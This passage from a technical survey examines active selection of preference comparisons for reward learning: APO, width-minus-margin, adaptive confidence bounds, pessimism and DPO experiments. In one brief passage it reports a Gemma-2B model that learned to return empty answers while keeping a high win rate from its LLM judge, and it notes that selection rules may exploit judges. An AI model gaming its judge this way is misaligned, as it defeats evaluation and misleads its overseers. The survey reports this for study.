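A pair's score is the distance by which its interval still overlaps zero. The score is negative once the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, and the pair then gets no more questions while any other pair is undecided.

Four invented pairs show how far the rules diverge.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Confidence interval | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 to 6.5 | APO, maximum difference |
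| B | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Greedy D-optimal design |
| C | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Width minus margin |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Entropy sampling |

Entropy sampling picks pair D, although the difference is tiny and its sign is settled. APO picks pair A, whose sign is also settled. Pair B has a wider interval than pair C, but more of it lies on one side of zero.

In the running example, with separate features for easy and hard prompts, the width-minus-margin rule puts about five times as many questions on the hard prompts as on the easy ones, because a 60% majority is harder to confirm than a 73% majority. APO would divide the questions almost evenly. But the additional labels don't help determine whether world + or world − is the actual one.

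Zhao and Jun also propose a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds and drops pairs once the sign of their reward difference is clear. At the end, it asks the raters all the questions from those rounds again, because the confidence widths in the proof hold only for comparisons fixed in advance. Ignoring logarithms, the leading term of its label count is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method, where the constant depends on the largest reward difference. The greedy rule skips the second labelling, so the proof does not justify its confidence widths.

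### A context that uniform sampling misses

Das and colleagues give the best-known argument against choosing contexts uniformly at random. Their example has N contexts, each with two responses, a and a′. The feature difference between a and a′ is (1, 0) in N − 1 of the contexts and (−1/2, √3/2) in the remaining one. The true weights are α·(1/2, √3/2), so the reward for a is higher by α/2 in every context.

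A learner asks T questions about contexts drawn uniformly at random. The chance that it never draws the odd one is (1 − 1/N)^T. Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1), so that a wins each comparison with probability 1 − 1/N, and the chance that all T answers favour a is again (1 − 1/N)^T. Both events happen together with probability

(1 − 1/N)^(2T) ≥ 1 − 2T/N.

With N = 1000 and T = 50, this is at least 0.9.

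When both happen, every label raises the estimate of the first weight, and none gives information about the second. The fit limits the weight vector to length α, so it puts all of that length on the first weight and returns θ̂ = (α, 0). This estimate picks the right response in the ordinary contexts. In the odd context, the predicted difference is −α/2, so the policy picks a′ and loses α/2 = ln 999 ≈ 6.9. The norm bound sets the second weight to zero, just as regularisation earlier determined whatever the labels did not.

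APO avoids the trap by asking about the odd context within its first two questions. If the first question is about an ordinary context, the odd context then has the larger width, so APO chooses it next. The probability of two wins, one in each kind of context, is 0.998. After two such wins, the constrained fit treats the two directions symmetrically and recovers the true weights exactly.

Das and colleagues define a policy's suboptimality as its loss in the worst context, which is 6.9 here. The value gap averages the loss over contexts. If all 1,000 are equally common, the gap is 6.9/1000, or about 0.007, whereas always choosing the worse response would make it 6.9. As N grows, the worst-context loss rises like ln N and the value gap falls like (ln N)/N. The theorem therefore matters most where a single rare mistake is unacceptable, as it might be for a question about a drug overdose. It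 is little reason to expect a low average value from uniform sampling.

The example is also a weaker case for adaptivity than it looks, because the features alone identify the odd context. A list of questions fixed in advance would do just as well if it covered both directions. The learner gains by looking at the candidates before it asks, and doesn't have to react to any answer.

### How many labels a better rule can save

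An example by Zhao and Jun does depend on the answers. It has d pairs, each with its own feature. The reward difference is 1 in d − 1 of the pairs and a small number ε in the last. The goal is to identify the better response in every pair.

Finding the sign of a difference takes a number of labels proportional to one over the square of that difference, so the close pair needs about 1/ε² labels and each of the others needs a constant number. APO equalises the widths, so it queries all pairs almost equally often until the close pair is settled, after about d/ε² labels. The width-minus-margin rule stops querying each clear pair once it is settled and finishes after about d + 1/ε² labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, APO needs 10,000 labels and the width-minus-margin rule needs 200. No list of comparisons fixed in advance could achieve this reduction, because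 the close pair can be identified only from the labels.

But the goal here is to learn the sign of every pair, not to find a policy with high value. If the 100 pairs belong to 100 equally common contexts, choosing the wrong response in the close pair lowers average true value by 0.1/100 = 0.001. A learner designed only to maximize average value could stop once it had settled the 99 clear pairs.

Zhao and Jun defend their target by arguing that a measure that checks only the chosen response cannot detect when a reward model finds the best of three answers but misorders the other two. This objection has some force, because a moderately optimised policy also gives the second- and third-best answers, so their order affects its value. But a sign error does more harm when the difference between answers is large, and their criterion counts all sign errors equally. They leave open how a reward model's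 performance affects the final policy.

A selection rule can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed only if useful comparisons are rare in the pool. Suppose they make up a share q of the pool and are all equally useful. A random sample of n/q comparisons contains about n useful ones, so even perfect selection reduces the number needed by at most a factor of 1/q. That limit is 1000 in Das and colleagues' example, where q is 1/1000, and 100 in Zhao and Jun's, where q is 1/100. It is only 20 if 5% of prompts are useful, and 2 if half the pool is.

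### Experiments in favour of active selection

Das and colleagues first tested APO on IMDb film reviews, using GPT-2, a small language model, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available pairs, chosen by APO, ranked held-out pairs more accurately than one trained on 40% chosen at random. They then trained a policy on each kind of reward model, using 10% of the pairs for APO and 40% for random selection. The APO policy won 60% of the comparisons between the two policies.

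Their second test used Gemma-2B on Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human preferences between helpful or harmless chatbot answers. The true reward came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. With 2,000 labels for each method, APO's policy again won 60:40. However, the experimenters had raised the share of pairs with a reward difference between −1 and 1 from roughly 43% in the source data to 56% in the training pool. They say they chose this mix to highlight the importance of selection. The result shows that APO can beat random selection when the pool contains many close pairs, but it is weaker evidence about an ordinary dataset. Both tests used the version of APO without labels in the matrix, so the gains come from a better spread over the features.

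Zhao and Jun compared their greedy rule with five alternatives on the same HH data: random selection, entropy sampling, a streaming rule, APO and D-optimal design. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained only a linear reward on its features, and added 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule was consistently the most accurate at ranking held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This pattern fits the greedy rule's better results, since its score combines the two approaches.

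They also tested whether the more accurate reward leads to better choices. For each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model picked one of eight answers, and two larger reward models graded the picks. The width-minus-margin rule scored higher than all five alternatives at three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The round-based algorithm was tested on 100 synthetic pairs in 15 dimensions. Forty of the pairs were close, and these all shared one direction, which differed from the true reward's. Entropy sampling did far worse than every other method because it kept querying the close pairs and neglected the other directions. The round-based algorithm did best at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, but the measure was the share of pairs whose estimated margin exceeds the estimated width, which is very close to what that algorithm optimises.

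In a broader benchmark, Shen and colleagues tested eight scores on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design rules, applied to last-layer features, gave the best and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts raised efficiency further.

Melikidze and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons and got the most mixed results. Thirty open models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, which doesn't use a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on each dataset from the same starting point. The table shows the gains over that starting point, measured by the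 mean of four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and by the RewardBench 2 score for the reward model.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
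| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best against worst of all answers | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large against small Qwen model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 in the first column of gains or 0.02 in the second. By that standard, all three older rules did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and none did better for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB find strong answers but then compare them with each other, which teaches the model little.

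Of the five rules that use uncertainty estimates, only the two new ones beat random selection on both measures. Both select for a large gap in reward between the two responses. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one random draw of the reward with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 randomly chosen ones.

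Lopsided pairs can work well for DPO even though they have the lowest Fisher information, because DPO does more than measure a reward difference. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, so pairing a strong answer with a weak one gives training a clear direction, and the judge rarely mislabels such a pair. Uncertainty estimates seem to contribute little to the fine-tuning gain, since always preferring the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one did even better, with no judging. The estimates matter more for the reward model, where the fixed Qwen pair did much worse than random selection, probably because it covers so few kinds of difference.

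### Experiments in which random selection did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a version of Muldrew's method against random selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate answers. The active rule first took the prompts with the most varied answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, with three random seeds per setting. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. The main outcome was the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO, according to the same judge that had supplied the labels.

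Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are well within the noise of three seeds, but random selection had the higher average in every combination with a GPT-5 judge. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B's win rate was 85% after random selection and 66% after active selection, while Llama-3.2-3B's was 86% and 79%. On general instructions with GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 55% after random selection and 49% after active selection, slightly less than the model it started from.

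Active selection did better where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver, a safety reward model, random selection lowered the average score on standard ability benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. The standard deviation across the random-selection runs was 15.9 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce such variance. But their results on general instructions suggest this is not a general rule, since Llama-3.2-3B with a weak judge lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

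The win rates need some caution because in one Gemma-2B run, the model ended up returning only empty answers and its win rate was still above 70%. A selection rule could therefore get a higher win rate because it exploits the judge faster.

Oh and colleagues attribute the null result to strong pretraining and to candidates that already suit the current model because it generated them. The source of the candidates may also explain why Melikidze and colleagues succeeded with rules that also favor large gaps. Their thirty models differ widely in ability, so some answers to a prompt are much better than others. Answers from a single model are closer in quality, so a large predicted gap between them is more likely to be a prediction error. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which was neither D-optimal design nor width minus margin.

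Active selection also took longer, at 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training compared with 9. Whether this matters depends on who labels the comparisons, since three minutes on one GPU cost far more than a label from a small language model but probably less than a physician's judgement. Even a small extra cost is wasted if labels for the selected comparisons are no more useful than labels for random ones.

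*LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on preferences from several teachers, reports a similar but weaker result. Picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as the budget gave a modest gain, and uniform sampling, which needs no uncertainty estimates, achieved most of the attainable return. Showing the teachers longer stretches of behaviour in each question helped considerably more than choosing which stretches to show.

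*ActiveDPO* (2025) selects comparisons by how strongly they would change the model's parameters, and it suggests two situations in which active selection is likely to help less than expected. First, without a correction, its score favours long responses because they produce larger gradients, so the learner may select for length rather than information. Second, the paper predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. Under the logistic model, one reason is that enough noise makes every label close to a coin flip, so all labels have nearly the same variance, and the estimated margins are too unreliable to show which pairs are still undecided.

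## Confidence bounds when the comparisons were chosen adaptively

Zhu and colleagues proved their error bound for a list of comparisons fixed before the first label arrived. An adaptive learner adds comparisons as the labels come in. It can fit the reward in the same way, but the bound no longer guarantees the fit's accuracy.

### Same likelihood, different sampling distribution

Each comparison contributes two factors to the probability of the full record: the probability that the learner chooses that comparison, given everything so far, and the probability of the label, given the comparison. The first depends on past data and the selection rule, but not on the unknown reward. It is the same for every candidate reward function, so it doesn't affect which one makes the record most probable. The log-loss and its minimum are therefore the same as for a fixed list of comparisons.

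Choosing comparisons adaptively changes how the estimate varies from one run to the next. Suppose a response truly wins half its comparisons, and the learner compares it a second time only if it won the first. Half the time the response loses the first comparison and ends with a win fraction of 0. A quarter of the time it wins and then loses, for a fraction of 0.5, and a quarter of the time it wins twice, for a fraction of 1. The average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375. If the learner always made two comparisons, the average would be 0.5. The adaptive average is lower because the learner collects a second label, which could offset an unrepresentative first one, only after a win.

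Other rules bias the estimate upwards. If a response truly wins 60% of its comparisons and the learner stops as soon as either side is two wins ahead, the observed win fraction averages about 0.636, because the learner tends to stop after a lucky streak. The width-minus-margin rule can exaggerate differences in the same way, because the learner stops comparing a pair once the winner looks clear.

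The average number of wins divided by the average number of comparisons still equals the true win rate. In the first example, the response averages 0.75 wins over an average of 1.5 comparisons, which is exactly half. The bias appears only when the learner divides the wins in a single run by the number of comparisons in that run, because that number depends on the wins.

### Why a fixed-list bound can fail

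Zhao and Jun take their confidence widths from Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*. For a feature difference z chosen in advance, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|z·(θ̂ − θ_w)| ≤ 3.5 · width(z) · √log(2(2 + m)/δ),

where m is the number of distinct comparisons and the width uses the curvature at the true weights. With the curvature at the fitted weights, the constant is 5.2.

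The theorem assumes that each label, given its own comparison, is independent of all the other comparisons on the list. The two-question example violates this assumption because the list contains a second comparison only if the first label was a win. Seeing a second comparison therefore makes the first label certain, when under the assumption it should still be a coin flip. Jun and colleagues themselves warn that learners who choose comparisons adaptively break the assumption.

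Checking an interval repeatedly causes a related failure. When two responses are equally good, a 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero 5% of the time at any one sample size fixed in advance. If the learner checks at ten evenly spaced points, the interval excludes zero at least once in about 19% of runs. With unlimited labels and continued checking, the interval eventually excludes zero with probability 1, so a learner that stops the first time this happens will always declare a winner.

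### Self-normalised martingale bounds

Let η_i = y_i − p_i be the noise in label i, where p_i is the true probability that a_i wins. Given the past, η_i has mean zero, even though earlier answers influenced which comparison was chosen. The running sum S_n = ∑ η_i z_i is therefore a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value is its current value. S_n is also the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true weights.

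Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), bounded such sums for all n at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every n,

S_nᵀ V_n⁻¹ S_n ≤ 2R² log( √(det V_n / det V_0) / δ ), where V_n = V_0 + ∑ z_i z_iᵀ.

V_0 is a fixed matrix such as ρI, and R measures the size of the noise and equals 1/2 for binary labels. The bound is *self-normalised* because V_n, which scales the sum, comes from the same adaptively chosen comparisons as the sum. The logarithm of the determinant grows roughly like d log n.

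The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues holds for adaptively chosen data. Their theorem lets each action depend on all earlier actions and outcomes, and they point out in their introduction that several earlier authors made errors by overlooking this dependence. Zhao and Jun are mistaken in citing the paper as another case of a bound that requires non-adaptive data, though they are right that the bound they use requires it. The ellipsoid is restricted to least squares with a linear response, so it does not directly cover a logistic fit.

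To get from the slope to the logistic weights, one also has to control the curvature. The crude way divides by γ, the smallest curvature any allowed comparison can have. Jun and colleagues describe a sharper bound, published by Faury and colleagues in 2020, that weights each comparison by the variance of its label. If the true weights have length at most B, its half-width is of order

width(z) · B^(3/2) · √(d + log(n/δ)).

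The bound for adaptively chosen comparisons holds simultaneously for every direction z and every n, but it is wider than the fixed-list bound by a factor of about √d, in addition to the factor in B.

### Likelihood-ratio sets

A second approach works with the log-loss directly. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, keep every weight vector that explains the labels almost as well as the fit does:

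C_n = { θ : ‖θ‖ ≤ B and ℓ_n(θ) − ℓ_n(θ̂_n) ≤ β_n² }.

Here ℓ_n is the log-loss on the first n labels and θ̂_n minimises it over weights of length at most B. If no feature vector is longer than L, the radius can be

β_n² = log(1/δ) + d log( max{e, 4eBLn/d} ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in C_n for every n, so the learner can check after each label and stop at any point.

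The proof starts from a ratio. Let M_n(θ) be the probability of the labels under θ divided by their probability under the true weights, which equals exp(ℓ_n(θ_w) − ℓ_n(θ)). Each new label multiplies M_n by the ratio of its two probabilities. If θ predicts a win with probability q and the true probability is p, the expected multiplier is

p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

This is true for any comparison the learner might have picked, so M_n behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets on θ at fair odds. By Ville's inequality, capital that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

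The learner cannot apply this to θ̂_n, which it picked after seeing the labels. Instead, the proof averages M_n(θ) over all weight vectors of length at most B, which amounts to dividing the gambler's capital among them in advance, so the game stays fair. It then finds a lower bound for the average by counting only the weights near θ̂_n, in a copy of the whole region shrunk by a factor c. That copy has a fraction c^d of the volume, and the loss inside it exceeds the minimum by at most 4BLnc. So unless the average ever reaches 1/δ,

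ℓ_n(θ_w) − ℓ_n(θ̂_n) < log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 4BLnc.

Choosing c = d/(4BLn), or 1 if that is smaller, gives the radius above.

For a single pair, one can compute the average exactly. Suppose a wins 70 of 100 comparisons, and average the likelihood of those results over all win rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight. This average is 427 times the likelihood of the same results under a tie. If the pair really were tied, the chance of ever reaching a ratio that high would be at most 1/427, even if the learner chose when to stop.

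Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this set for their own method. When they centre its random reward draws on the current estimate, each new policy, and so each new comparison, depends on earlier labels. They turn the likelihood-ratio set into an ellipsoid, using the fact that the loss rises at least in proportion to γ times the squared distance from the fit. With κ = 1/γ, the squared error in the norm of V_n = ρI + ∑ z_i z_iᵀ is then of order

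κ · [log(1/δ) + d log(n/d)] + ρ.

The error itself grows with √κ in the adaptive bound, but with κ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. If reward differences can reach 5, the factor is about 12 instead of 150, so the adaptive bound is better in this respect than the older one for fixed lists. A confidence set based on the curvature matrix of the log-loss would avoid √κ at this stage. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues still prefer V_n because updating its inverse after each comparison takes little computation, and because √κ would appear in the regret bound anyway.

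### Asking the selected questions again

The round-based algorithm of Zhao and Jun meets the conditions of the fixed-list theorem by collecting new labels. The learner plans each round using only the labels from earlier rounds, so the list is fixed once the round begins, and the theorem applies to a fit on that round's labels alone. The theorem does not apply to a single fit to all the rounds together, because the early answers influenced which comparisons were chosen later. The algorithm therefore has raters label every comparison from the main rounds a second time and computes the final reward from the new answers only.

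Only the old answers influenced which comparisons are on the list. In the two-question example, the list has one or two comparisons, and the new answers give an average win fraction of 0.5 either way. This works only if the second answer is a new random draw. A rater who remembers the first answer, or a language model that always gives the same one, would repeat the old answer and reproduce the bias.

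The second pass doubles the number of labels from the main rounds. Zhao and Jun count only the first pass in the proof of their label bound, but counting both would change only the bound's unspecified constant. For a fixed budget, the final fit uses at most half the labels, so its standard errors are at least √2 times as large as those of a fit to all of them.

Jun and colleagues' algorithm SupLogistic instead separates choosing from estimating by distributing the labels over about log₂ T buckets, where T is the total number of rounds. It decides whether a label enters a bucket without looking at the outcomes already in it, and uses one further bucket only to compute the confidence widths. No comparison has to be repeated, but each estimate uses only the labels in its own bucket, and Jun and colleagues consider this waste a major obstacle to practical use. The separation is also easy to get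 wrong. They found that an earlier algorithm of this type had a flaw in its sampling scheme that invalidated its published regret bound.

### What the bounds cost in width and labels

To show how much the methods differ, the table gives their 95% intervals for the reward difference in the pair with 70 wins in 100 comparisons. The estimated difference is 0.85, and the intervals assume that the true difference lies between −5 and 5.

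| Method | Interval | Valid if the learner chooses when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.42 to 1.27 | No |
| Fixed-list bound of Jun and colleagues | −1.6 to 3.3 | No |
| Likelihood averaged over all win rates | 0.17 to 1.59 | Yes |
| Likelihood-ratio set of Lee and colleagues | −0.12 to 1.96 | Yes |
| Ellipsoid with the curvature at the estimate | −1.6 to 3.3 | Yes |
| Ellipsoid with the smallest possible curvature | −4.9 to 5 | Yes |

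For a single pair, loose constants widen the confidence interval more than adaptivity does. The likelihood-ratio set is narrower than the proven bound for a fixed list of comparisons, even though it also allows for adaptive choices. Converting the set to an ellipsoid saves computation, because the learner gets each pair's interval from a formula instead of solving an optimisation problem, but it loses much of the precision. In simulated two-dimensional problems, Lee and colleagues found that a learner using the original set had lower regret than one using the ellipsoid.

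With many features, the fixed-list bound is narrower because its width does not grow with √d. But it applies only once the squared width of every compared pair is at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)). The squared widths, each multiplied by the variance of its label, always add up to d, and no label has a variance above 1/4. Meeting this condition therefore takes more than 4d² labels, or over four million for 1,000 features, however well the learner chooses them.

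Suppose the learner has five million labels, spread evenly over the features and mostly from close pairs, with feature differences of length at most 1 and B = 5. The fixed-list bound then allows an error of roughly 0.6 in a typical compared difference. The likelihood-ratio set allows more than 4, when the largest possible difference is 5. Re-asking is therefore better for a learner that can collect millions of fresh labels. With far fewer labels, the fixed-list bound does not apply, and the likelihood-ratio set is valid but barely narrows the range of most differences. A useful guarantee with a realistic number of labels requires a reward with few effective features.

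Jun and colleagues face the same choice. Their algorithm for finding the best option takes extra samples in each round to keep the fixed-list bound valid. A variant uses the bound of Faury and colleagues instead and drops those samples. The variant needs fewer labels when the permitted failure probability is very small, but can need more when there are many features or the true weights are large.

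### The assumption about the labels

All these bounds assume that the logistic model holds with the true reward, so that, given the past, a_i wins with probability σ(θ_w·z_i). If this assumption fails, the noise around the model's prediction may not have mean zero, and the gambler's odds may not be fair. Fresh answers to the same questions don't help, because they come from the same raters. In the running example, if the hard prompts have their own feature, the intervals narrow around the fitted reward difference of 0.41, while the true difference is 10 in world + and −10 in world −.

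## Bounds on the value lost when the logistic model is correct

If the logistic model holds with the true reward, the confidence sets from the previous section contain the true weights with high probability. This section bounds how much true value a policy can still lose because the reward differences are uncertain.

### From reward error to value loss

In one context, let a* be the response with the highest true reward and â the response with the highest proxy reward. A policy that maximises the proxy gives â and loses r_w(a*) − r_w(â). The proxy ranks â at least as high as a*, so r̂(a*) − r̂(â) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot make the result smaller:

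r_w(a*) − r_w(â) ≤ [r_w(a*) − r_w(â)] − [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)].

The right side is the error in the estimated reward difference between the best response and the chosen one. This is the single-context form of the earlier bound on the value gap, D_w(π̂) − D_w(π^w).

An error in an estimated difference reduces value only if it is large enough to reverse the order of two responses. If a* is better than another response by 0.3, an error of 0.2 leaves the choice between them unchanged, while an error of 0.4 in the wrong direction reverses it and loses 0.3. So if no estimated difference is off by more than ε, the value gap is at most ε, regardless of the number of responses.

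None of the bounds below apply to the running example, because its labels on hard prompts do not follow the logistic model. The fitted advantage of the full answer on those prompts is 0.41. If that were also the true advantage, a learner that got every hard prompt wrong would lose only 5% of 0.41, or about 0.02, and about 100 labels on hard prompts would usually be enough to get them right.

### Coverage

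For a linear reward, let z be the feature difference between a* and â, and let M = Σ_D + ρI, as in the estimation bound for a fixed list. The loss in the context is θ_w·z. By the inequality above and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

θ_w·z ≤ (θ_w − θ̂)·z ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ_w‖_M · √(zᵀM⁻¹z).

The estimation bounds in the earlier sections limit the first factor, which is roughly the error on pairs like those the raters compared. The second factor, the *coverage factor*, is large when few comparisons measured the direction of z.

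Suppose two separate features matter and only 1% of the comparisons involve the second. The coverage factor for a unit difference in that feature is 1/√0.01 = 10. The other 99% of comparisons give no information about it. Since the error shrinks like 1/√n, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many labels as it would if every comparison involved the second feature.

Because true value is linear in the features, one can bound the value gap by averaging z over contexts before computing the coverage factor. If the chosen policy's responses are too long on half the prompts and too short by the same amount on the other half, the differences in length cancel, and uncertainty about the weight on length does not affect the bound.

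However, z depends on â, which nobody knows before the fit. Maximising the proxy favours responses whose rewards the fit overestimates, and the largest overestimates tend to occur where comparisons are scarce. A learner that simply maximises the proxy therefore needs comparisons that cover both the best response and every response it might wrongly choose.

### Four responses and one misleading label

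Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the plain fit loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons the learner has. The case has one context and four responses, and the true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1. Raters compare a1 with a2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a2 with a3 in the other. They never see the best response, a4.

| Response | Features | True reward | Proxy reward after an upset |
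|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Responses a1 and a2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them measures the second weight. With many labels, its estimate is close to 0.1. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison of a2 with a3. Although a2 is worse by 1, it wins with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If it wins, the fit makes the first weight as large as the norm bound allows, which gives the proxy rewards in the last column when n is large. The policy then chooses a1 and loses 1.0, so the expected loss is about 0.27. The theorem gives the smaller figure of 0.1 because its proof uses a cruder estimate of the probability.

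With n = 10,000, the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the compared pairs is about 0.03, even after the upset, and the proxy orders 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs correctly. Both figures improve as n grows, while the loss stays at 1.0. A low average reward error does not guarantee a small value gap, because the average gives the one badly estimated difference a weight of only 1/n, while the policy's choice depends entirely on that difference.

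The example is more artificial than "for any n" suggests, because exactly one comparison involves a3 however large n is, so a3's share of the data shrinks as n grows. If 1% of the comparisons involved a3, a total of about 2,000 comparisons would usually be enough for the plain fit to choose a4. The result therefore concerns pairs whose number of labels stays small as the dataset grows. Such pairs are common in language modelling, since most possible responses never appear in any comparison.

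### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is *pessimism*: score each policy by the lowest value consistent with the confidence set, and choose the policy with the highest such score. For a linear reward the score has a closed form. Let u = E_x[φ(x, π(x))] − v be the policy's average feature vector minus a reference vector v, and let f be the radius of the confidence set. The score is

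θ̂·u − f · √(uᵀM⁻¹u).

The penalty is the radius times the policy's coverage factor. In the four-response example, setting v to the features of a3 gives a3 a score of zero. The coverage factor of a4 is √(n/(n − 1)), or nearly 1, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. The coverage factors of a1 and a2 grow like √n, which cancels the shrinking radius, so their penalties do not shrink to zero. One label is not enough to rule out that a2 is much worse than a3. The learner starts with a3, which loses only 0.1, and switches to a4 once the lower bound on a4's reward rises above zero. With an ordinary 95% interval, that takes about 1,500 comparisons.

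The general theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value gap of the pessimistic policy is at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + ρB² ) · √(u_wᵀM⁻¹u_w),

where u_w is the vector u for the best policy π^w. No other policy's coverage appears.

The proof splits the value gap into three parts. The first is the score of π^w minus the score of the chosen policy, which is at most zero because the learner chose the policy with the highest score. The second is the chosen policy's score minus its true value relative to v, which is also at most zero because the score is a lower bound. The third is the true value of π^w minus its score, which is at most twice the penalty for π^w. In terms of the earlier identity, pessimism prevents the proxy from overestimating the chosen policy, so the only remaining risk is that it underestimates the best one.

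The same proof bounds the shortfall relative to any other policy, using that policy's coverage factor instead of the one for the best policy, π^w. So even if the data cover π^w poorly, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of the policies that the data cover well. The proof also holds however the learner chose its comparisons, provided the confidence set contains the true weights. A learner that chooses comparisons adaptively can therefore use one of the wider sets from the previous section.

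The reference vector v does not affect which policy is truly best, but a poor choice can make the bound very loose. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so no comparison measures the first weight. With v = 0, the coverage factor of the first response grows without limit as ρ shrinks, even though the data determine which response is better. Setting v to the features of the second response makes the factor at most 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data. If v is instead the average feature vector of the base policy, the score becomes a lower bound on the gain over that policy.

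### A matching lower bound

Could a cleverer method do better with the same comparisons? Zhu and colleagues prove that, up to constants, it could not. Consider all problems with d features in which the best policy's coverage factor is at most Λ. For any method there is such a problem on which the method loses at least

C · Λ · √(d/n),

provided that d is above 6, Λ is at least 2, and n is at least a constant times dΛ².

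The construction uses d/3 equally common contexts with three responses each. In each context, a1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than a2, independently of the other contexts. A fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons are between a1 and a3, and the rest are between a2 and a3. If Λ is 10 and each context receives 1,000 comparisons, only 20 of them involve a1. A reward difference estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of about 0.45, so if a1 is better or worse by 0.2, the learner is close to guessing in every context. The √d arises because spreading the same labels over more contexts leaves fewer for each.

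The upper and lower bounds depend on Λ, d and n in the same way, but only the upper bound depends on γ, the smallest curvature of the log-loss. Zhu and colleagues call their method optimal up to constant factors, treating 1/γ as a constant even though it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is therefore still unknown whether the method is near-optimal when that range is wide.

### The KL penalty as a substitute

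Computing the pessimistic score for a neural network is impractical in general. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. The penalty does this only if the base policy avoids poorly covered responses. In the four-response example, suppose the base policy gives each response a quarter of the time and λ = 1. After an upset, π_λ gives a1 or a2 about 80% of the time, and its true value is −0.74, compared with −0.45 for the base policy.

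Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, also point out that poor coverage remains a problem under the KL penalty. They study the plain fit with a linear reward and exact optimisation of the penalised objective. Their coverage coefficient depends on the direction in feature space that the comparisons measure least. For fixed coverage, their bound on the value gap is of order

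(1/λ) · KL(π^w ‖ π_0) + √(d/n).

The first term bounds the true reward lost because of the penalty, a loss that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward. The best penalised policy scores at least as high as π^w on the penalised objective, so its true reward can fall below that of π^w by at most the reduction in penalty. If π^w always gives one particular response, KL(π^w ‖ π_0) is the average of −log π_0 for that response. In the running example, this divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the base policy gives the best response once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8, and the penalty may reduce true reward by as much as 0.14 even at λ = 100.

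For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace √(d/n) with λd_P/n, where d_P is the number of policy parameters. Raising λ enlarges this term and shrinks the other. With λ of order √(n/d_P), the DPO bound also falls as 1/√n. In that comparison, the separate reward model has the advantage if the reward is simpler than the policy.

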